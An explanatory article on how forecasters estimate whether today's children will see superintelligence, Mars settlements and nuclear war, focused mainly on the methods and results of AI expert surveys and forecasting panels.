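# Will today's children live through machine superintelligence, settlements beyond Earth and nuclear war? How such timelines are estimated

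## The question and the terms needed to answer it

On 26 May 2017 Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, published an article on Motherboard, Vice's technology site, about what a child born then could plausibly expect to witness. *Today's Kids Could Live Through Machine Superintelligence, Martian Colonies, and a Nuclear Attack* covered eight prospects, including the reversal of ageing and the collapse of the global ecosystem. Forecasters have since done a good deal of work on the three in the title.

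Nobody has built a superintelligence or settled another planet, and no two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes, so forecasters cannot count past cases. Researchers instead poll specialists, convene panels of people with good forecasting records, extend measured trends, estimate a yearly risk from past near misses, or work from engineering schedules. Torres used a poll for superintelligence, announced plans for Mars, and a yearly risk for nuclear attack.

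### What the 2017 predictions rested on

Torres wrote that nearly every AI expert in "one survey" agreed that at least one machine superintelligence would exist by the end of the century. Torres did not name the survey. Three surveys from the preceding years could be the one Torres meant, but none supports the claim as worded.

The poll with the closest numbers is one that James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran by email after AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people replied, out of more than 200 registrations, and that nearly 90% of those who replied expected artificial general intelligence before 2100. But respondents could each define the term for themselves, the question did not mention superintelligence, and people who attend such a conference are hardly representative of AI experts.

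Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and 170 of 549 people responded. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines able to do most human professions would exist by 2075. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of such machines was 75%, but only 50% among respondents drawn from the 100 most cited AI authors. Multiplying 90% by 75% gives about a two-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2105. This is a rough estimate, since medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply, but it is well short of near-unanimity that superintelligence will arrive by 2100.

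Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association directly about superintelligence and described the survey in MIT Technology Review (2016). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected superintelligence someday, but more than 25 years off. That answer could mean 2050 or 2300.

Torres distinguished human-level AI from superintelligence more carefully that October, in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Torres wrote that, based on surveys, human-level AI would almost certainly arrive by the end of the century. Superintelligence in the same period was a further step, which Torres considered likely if scholars such as the philosopher David Chalmers are right.

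The case for Martian colonies rested on announcements. Elon Musk had said that SpaceX would build a city on Mars "in our lifetimes". KQED's *Elon Musk Aims to Colonize Mars in Our Lifetime* covers the speech in which he set out his plan to put people on Mars within a decade and eventually have at least a million living there in a self-sustaining city. Torres also quoted NASA (2014), which was developing the means to send humans to an asteroid by 2025 and to Mars in the 2030s, goals set out in a law and a national policy of 2010. Neither Musk nor NASA attached a probability. These plans could happen on schedule if the money, engineering and political will all hold, and a forecaster still has to estimate the chance that they do.

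Only the nuclear prediction came with a number that can be projected over a lifetime. Torres took it from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptologist who turned to nuclear risk in the 1980s. Hellman put the chance of a nuclear bomb going off at roughly 1% a year, which compounds to almost 10% over 10 years and 40% over 50.

### Several events under one name

Each of these predictions could refer to a range of events, and the estimated date or probability depends heavily on which one the forecaster means.

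Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes common usage in much the same way, but notes that definitions vary. They differ on which humans the machine has to match, at which tasks, and at what cost. For Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, AGI is a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people, on a scale where 100% means AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile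 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

A machine could easily meet one of these definitions and miss another. One that did all office work superbly, but at ten times the cost of a human, would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test on price alone. One that knew more than any professor but could not store new long-term memories would fail the well-educated-adult standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this sort of uneven profile in the AI systems of 2024 and 2025, which therefore did not count as AGI by that standard.

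Some researchers reject human intelligence as the standard for judging machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may well be a better account of intelligence, but using it to date an event still requires someone to decide how fast a system must adapt.

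The same term can mean different things in different surveys. Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use the term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This later, stricter definition matters for current surveys.

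Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose wording Etzioni put to the AI fellows. Torres's 2017 article used a broader definition, a general machine intelligence that exceeds the human level. A machine slightly better than people at everything would meet Torres's definition but not Bostrom's.

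Predictions about humans on Mars can refer to three different events. A crew could land and come home, a base could house rotating crews supplied from Earth, or a settlement could become self-sustaining, able to carry on if the ships stopped coming. NASA's sentence was about sending humans, while Musk's city would be a self-sustaining settlement. Torres's reason for wanting colonies was that a species spread over more places is more likely to survive, and only a self-sustaining settlement gives that protection. NASA's sentence, which was half of the evidence, was therefore about a much easier event than the one the argument needed.

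A nuclear attack might involve one bomb or thousands. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that some nuclear wars would not be global catastrophes, such as an attack with a few high-altitude explosions meant to produce an electromagnetic pulse. Hellman's figures have been applied to more than one outcome. In Torres's article, the 1% is the chance of a bomb going off. In Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*, Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports Hellman's estimate that a person has a 10% or more risk of dying early because of nuclear war.

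An event cannot be more probable than another event it requires. Every full-scale nuclear war includes a first detonation, so anyone who accepts a 1% annual chance of such a war has to put the annual chance of a detonation at 1% or higher. Likewise, a city on Mars by 2100 cannot be more likely than a landing there by then.

### Reading a forecast

Suppose people on two islands have talked for years about a road tunnel linking the islands, and a forecaster estimates how likely the tunnel is to have opened by various dates. The numbers are invented.

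| By the end of | 2030 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tunnel has opened | 4% | 28% | 40% | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Probability, assuming it opens by 2100 | 5% | 35% | 50% | 62.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Age of a child born in 2026 | 4 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 49 | 74 |

Each percentage is a probability, a degree of confidence that one can check only over many forecasts. About 28 in 100 of the events that a good forecaster rates at 28% should happen. The first row of percentages is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year, so it never falls from one year to the next. Researchers can ask about such a distribution by naming a year and asking for the probability, or by naming a probability and asking for the year. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents the first way and half the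 second.

The forecaster's median is 2050, the year by which the tunnel is as likely as not to have opened. People often misread a median as a prediction that the event will happen in that year. This forecaster gives only a 10% chance that the tunnel will open from 2046 to 2050, and a 20% chance that it won't open this century.

A group's median is its middle answer. If three forecasters have medians of 2035, 2050 and 2120, the group's median is 2050, but the average is 2068 because the one late answer raises it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the average was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000. Both figures exclude respondents who ticked "never". They made up 4.1% of respondents on the 50% question and 16.5% on the 90% question, so the much-quoted 2075, the median for a 90% chance, leaves out about one respondent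 in six.

The second row of percentages is a conditional forecast. It assumes that the tunnel opens by 2100 and so excludes the 20% of cases in which it does not. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the event has happened by year $t$, the conditional probability is $F(t)/F(2100)$. Here that means dividing each unconditional probability by 0.8, which moves the median from 2050 to 2045.

A sceptic's answers can shift by much more than five years. Suppose a sceptic gives the tunnel a 15% chance of opening by 2060 and a 30% chance by 2100. If asked when it will open, assuming it opens by 2100, they would answer 2060, even though they think it probably won't open this century. The year therefore means little without the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for both when it asks about AGI. Panel members give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel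 will agree that AGI exists, and then the year this will happen, assuming it does.

Forecasts can also be conditional on the state of the world. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and so did Grace and colleagues. A full-scale nuclear war would surely be such a disruption. Their HLMI forecasts are therefore for a world without such a war, and anyone combining them with an estimate of nuclear risk has to adjust them for the possibility of war.

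### Events that arrive once and events that can strike in any year

The tunnel, like a technology, is finished once and then stays in place. It has to be built in stages, and an observer can track the funding and the digging. The chance that it opens in any given year starts near zero and rises as the work nears its end. Evidence about progress changes the expected date, which is why AI forecasters look at trends in what machines can do and ask researchers how much work is left.

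A nuclear war could start in any year, without decades of construction first. If 2027 passes without one, the risk in 2028 may be about the same. The natural measure is therefore a yearly risk rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin heavily weighted towards peace. The coin had come up peace 66 times by the time of writing, but it teetered on its edge in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman thinks the worst month of that crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over those 66 years. Since nobody can predict when the next such month will come, the model applies the same rate to every future year.

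This assumption is convenient but, as Hellman acknowledges, plainly false in detail. It shows why "the probability of nuclear war" has no meaning without a stated period. At 1% a year, a child with an expected lifetime of 85 years is more likely than not to see a nuclear war. In the course handout *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) puts the risk to a child at about 10% if the chance is one in 1,000 a year, and about 1% if it is one in 10,000.

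Settlement beyond Earth shares features of both. A first landing happens once, like the tunnel, and depends on engineering that observers can follow. But a base needs supplies and funding every year, and a government or company can abandon it, so a settlement might be founded and closed within a child's lifetime.

A child born in 2026 turns 24 in 2050 and 74 in 2100. The children Torres wrote about will be 33 and 83 in those years, so the younger child does not need to live as long to see the end of the century, but must still survive to 74. Revising a forecast has a different effect for each kind of event. If a forecaster moves the arrival of a technology from 2060 to 2040, the child is 14 instead of 34 when it arrives and lives with it for longer. If a forecaster halves a constant yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.5%, there is no predicted date to change, but the chance of at least one war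 between the child's first birthday and the end of 2100 falls from a little over half to about 31%.

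## How AI researchers are surveyed about human-level machines

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is estimated to have a 50% chance of arriving, which moved from 2061 to 2042 over the four rounds. These years are calculated from individual responses, and some steps in the calculation strongly affect the result.

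### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The two earlier rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The team collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, 1,607 of which failed. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. A pilot had shown that a $50 reward raised the response rate, so the team offered one to everyone.

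Most respondents saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. The HLMI analysis uses answers from 1,714 respondents, who first read a definition of HLMI and an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A random half then estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other questions in the survey use 50 years as the last period. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.

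A few people entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, and the team converted those answers. It deleted the answers from 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones. It recorded "never" as 100 million years.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Half the respondents have now supplied years and the other half probabilities, so nobody can average the answers as they stand. Grace and colleagues therefore turn each person's three points into a complete cumulative distribution. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, quickly or slowly depending on two numbers:

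$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that HLMI has arrived within $t$ years, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

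In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years had median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These medians come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data for AI Impacts. For a respondent who gave these three answers, a gamma distribution with shape $k$ of about 1.6 and scale $\theta$ of about 15.5 years is a good fit.

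| Years after the 2023 survey | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the respondent stated | 10% | | 50% | | 90% |
| The fitted curve | 9% | 24% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Median answer of people who received periods instead | | 10% | 30% | 50% | |

The curve passes within a percentage point of all three answers. It also supplies probabilities the respondent did not give, such as 24% by 2033 and 82% by 2063.

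The last row shows that the form of the question greatly changes the answer. Respondents got one form or the other at random, so the two groups should hold the same views. Yet the median answer from people given periods was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the curve built from the other group's answers is at 82% by then. After fitting and averaging, the group given probabilities reaches 50% in 17 years and the group given periods reaches it in 34. That is 2040 or 2057, when a child born in 2026 will be 14 or 31.

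Grace and colleagues found the same effect in the earlier rounds. They do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This is fair given that uncertainty, but the published date then falls between two quite different answers and describes neither group well.

In the last step, the team averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. If three people's curves are at 1%, 5% and 90% in some year, the average curve is at 32%. Averaging the years instead wouldn't work well, because a few people who answer "never" would dominate the result. With "never" entered as 100 million years, the mean time until a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years.

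The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which was 2047 in the 2023 round. This differs from the middle respondent's forecast, though the two are easily confused. Among respondents given probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2043. Among those given periods, the median chance was 50% only for 2063.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

| Survey | Respondents | Average curve reaches 50% for HLMI | Average curve reaches 50% for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
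|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, the figure first published. The team later cleaned the data and changed the code slightly, which moved it to 2060.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Neither the wider set of venues nor the form of the question seems to explain the jump. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like everyone else. Even the respondents who were given periods, the more cautious group, estimated 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 for both groups combined the year before.

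The jump was much larger than any change in the respondents' nearer forecasts. Grace and colleagues had asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. A task expected within a decade can't move 13 years closer, but that explains only some of the difference.

The early end of the forecast didn't move with the middle. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, the 2022 respondents by 2029 and the 2023 respondents by 2027. So researchers had long seen a small chance of early arrival, and the change by 2023 was a shift of probability from the second half of the century to the first.

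AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the design. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who had replied, and analysed the remaining 1,580. Their average forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, 18 years after the survey. The 2016 survey had put that date 45 years away, which would have left 37 years by 2024.

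These answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and they predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. A survey held today would quite likely produce a year earlier than 2042, though this is a guess rather than a finding. It is based on the direction of the last two rounds and on the fact that AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics more than two decades before the 2023 respondents expected.

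### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents were asked instead about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2023 survey, their average curve reached a 50% probability in 2116, 69 years after the HLMI curve. In the 2024 survey, it did so in 2098. Under the 2024 forecasts, a child born in 2026 would be 16 in the HLMI year and 72 in the FAOL year.

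The two sets of answers can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could surely do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while in Adamczewski's rerun of the published method FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051. The survey assigns its questions to respondents at random, so a difference in who answered can't explain this gap.

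Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse would therefore give a later date for FAOL. Respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption to produce a 69-year gap, though.

Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. This makes them consider the hardest cases just before the general question. The HLMI question has no such preparation, and "every task" is easy to accept in the abstract. Respondents often named jobs similar to their own. When the team sorted the answers,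 the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56.

People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task". Or they may read FAOL as a question about machines replacing workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contains this last misreading, describing the FAOL estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists in these forecasts read the question that way, some respondents who had only a few minutes to answer probably did too.

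The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has existed since the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reported a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. By 2023 the median was 70 years among people who were given probabilities. So estimates for FAOL have moved in the same direction as those for HLMI, and the gap was smaller in 2024 than in any earlier round. It is still 56 years, and no experiment has yet distinguished between the explanations. A survey could test them by dropping the four occupations from the form given to a random half of the respondents, or by adding the line about disruption, and comparing the two halves' dates.

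### How much the analysis changes the result

Adamczewski went through the processing of the 2023 answers step by step and replaced each part to see what moved.

Curve fitting had little effect on the average forecast. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points exactly but usually misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the individual fits are extremely poor. This is partly because the fitting rule minimises squared gaps, which treats an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%. When Adamczewski used a rule that penalises such errors, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points, the average curve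 barely changed. Most fits were acceptable to begin with, and the bad ones had little effect on an average over so many people.

The method of combining respondents' forecasts matters more. One can take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. If three respondents' curves give 1%, 5% and 90% for a year, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The FAOL data for 2040 and 2060 look roughly like this, with most respondents close to zero and a minority high. For 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average is close to almost nobody's forecast.

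The biggest change comes from treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun puts FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. The move from 2047 to 2073 is due almost entirely to the pooling, since the mean and the median give similar 50% years for each question separately. The choice between them matters at the ends of the curve. The pooled analysis, which uses the median, reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the original analysis did for either question using the mean. The median doesn't depend on how low the most doubtful respondents' estimates are. But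 if a quarter of respondents stay near zero for centuries, the mean can't reach 80% however sure the rest are, which is why the original FAOL curve doesn't reach it until 2843.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that using the median is. He makes a good case that reporting only the HLMI year misleads people. Of the seven academic articles he found that cited the 2023 survey for either date, six gave only the HLMI result and one gave both.

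He also recommends showing how much people disagree. In the pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measures the average opinion. It shrank in 2023 because more people answered, although they were no closer to agreement. Many respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When the team asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

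One could object to any pooling on the grounds that a person who would say 2043 on one form and 2116 on another may have no settled opinion to measure. Adamczewski grants that a purist could call expert opinion here undefined or unstable. He replies that the original analysis already merges the two forms of the HLMI question, whose answers differ by 17 years, so anyone who rejects merging would have to reject 2047 as well.

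Grace gives a similar reply to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Her team deliberately varies the wording to measure how much it affects the answers, and reports the results. She concedes that the forecasts are often inconsistent and that nobody should treat them as highly reliable. But governments already act on guesses about AI, mostly unstated ones, and she would rather they had the stated guesses of a few thousand people who know the technology. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2042 and 2098.

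### From human-level machines to superintelligence

HLMI is not yet superintelligence, and AI Impacts has asked about the step from one to the other in three ways. In one, respondents estimate how likely it is that, a given time after HLMI, AI will be vastly better than humans at all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for two years after HLMI and 60% for 30 years after. The 60% falls between the 75% from Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole and the 50% from the most cited authors among them. AI Impacts' respondents start from a more advanced machine, so one might have expected them to think superintelligence would follow sooner.

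In answer to a second question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be dramatically faster 30 years after.

In the third, respondents rate how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster. People call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 12% of respondents in 2016 called the argument quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely, so half gave it at least roughly even odds. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was again "about even".

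Researchers' answers about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level machines have scarcely changed in seven years. The only one of these medians to move was the 30-year figure for vastly superhuman AI, which rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022. Over the same seven years, the HLMI date came 14 years closer.

If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly superhuman AI has a 60% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077, when a child born in 2026 will be 51, is at least 30%. It would be somewhat higher if we included the possibility that HLMI arrives after 2047 and quickly leads to vastly superhuman AI. This calculation is as rough as the earlier one with Müller and Bostrom's figures, and starting from the FAOL date would give a much lower result. Even so, 30% or more by 2077 is a serious probability, though far below the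 near-certainty for the century that Torres reported in 2017.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post that presented the 2023 results, raised the most common objection to the survey, which is that with a 15% response rate, the results depend on who replies. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who replied.

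AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would cover extreme risks. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. People who work on AI safety probably do respond more often, but there are few of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which sets a rough upper limit on their share of respondents. Grace also cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

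People who consider human-level AI a remote fantasy have less reason to spend 15 minutes answering questions about when it will arrive, even for $50, so they may be underrepresented in the survey. The strongest reply is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This is a good test, but it covers only extinction risk, and the dates could still be skewed.

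Grace and colleagues tested whether non-response skewed the predicted dates by comparing people who replied with people who didn't. Most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, who were only 84% as likely to respond as the average and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for this would make the estimated date slightly earlier. Neither years in the field nor citation counts made a significant difference. These checks cover traits that can be looked up, such as where someone studied, so they can't show whether people who didn't reply held different opinions. That uncertainty was greater in 2024 than before, because about 90% of those invited did not respond.

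The invitation list also leaves people out. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some from universities. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but their careers and often their money are tied to rapid progress, which could bias them. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show which of these matters more.

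A small survey from October 2026 produced far earlier dates. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, together two-thirds of the sample. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Just over half said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

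This result and the 2042 forecast come from surveys with different definitions, dates and respondents, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers have brought their forecast forward by a decade. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. That leaves out physical work and cost, and "a wide range" is much less than "every task", so a respondent could consistently say that AGI in this sense exists today and that HLMI is 20 years away. The Cybernews respondents also answered almost two years later than AI Impacts' did, after a great deal of progress, and they were not drawn from the same six venues. No one can tell from the totals how much each difference contributed to the gap.

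The same respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said it exists already, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. The survey had only about a hundred respondents, so the 5.9% represents six people. Two-thirds of all respondents thought AGI was already here or less than about five years away, but that share could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction through chance alone, even if Cybernews had picked its sample at random.

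## What forecasting panels, prediction sites, company leaders and the public expect of AI

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers in each round and does not reward accurate answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month and pays prizes for accurate forecasts. Its members expect AGI considerably later than users of the prediction site Metaculus, who in turn expect it later than the heads of AI companies.

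### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or waves. Each wave has five or six questions, such as how much electricity AI will use or how well it will do on a hard mathematics test. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions, as do 60 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions.

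The institute looked for experts whom a government might consult, such as highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank researchers. It listed about 4,000 people across the four groups, and roughly 7% of them completed a survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed. This is a better check on non-response than comparing citation counts, because ties to effective altruism better predict a person's views on AI.

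Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Superforecasters spent 90. The accuracy prizes depend on proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports the probability $p$. If the penalty is the squared gap between $p$ and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, the expected penalty is

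$$0.3(1-p)^2+0.7p^2$$

This is smallest at $p=0.3$, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the forecaster's score on average. The incentive works only if somebody can settle the question while the panel still exists.

### The forecasts from spring 2026

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2047.

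The heading in the institute's post gives 2050 as the median without stating the condition. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% removes that condition.

| By the end of | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' probability, assuming it happens by 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| The same without that assumption | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Age of a child born in 2026 | 13 | 24 | 39 | 74 |

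On this rough reckoning, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when the child is 31.

It is also somewhat unclear which event the panel was dating, because the post defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, judged by how well professionals performed in 2025, and stay within a limit on cost. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. A machine that beat nine lawyers in ten, but not the best lawyer, could meet the first definition and not the second. Beating the best people at almost all such work is close to superintelligence. The institute presents its results under the first, more detailed definition, so panelists more likely used that one. If they used the second, 2050 is their date for a much harder achievement.

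Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, which asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among panelists who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual answers often moved further than the averages, with 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

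Experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, although their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. They may think AI could matter as much as agriculture without being AGI. Part of the gap may also be statistical, because the 20% comes from the median expert, while the 35% is an average, which a confident minority can raise.

The experts disagree a good deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the spread in forecasts from the first three waves came from differences between individuals, and half from individuals' own uncertainty. Profession explained little of the disagreement, as computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups. This is some evidence that company researchers don't expect much faster progress than academics, but it is weak because only 20 of the 76 industry members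 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

No instrument can detect AGI, and people may argue for years about whether it has arrived, so the institute asks its panelists to forecast what the panel will conclude. It can later survey the panel, count the votes and score the forecasts. Its researchers also trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. Even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still forecast accurately how many colleagues will agree.

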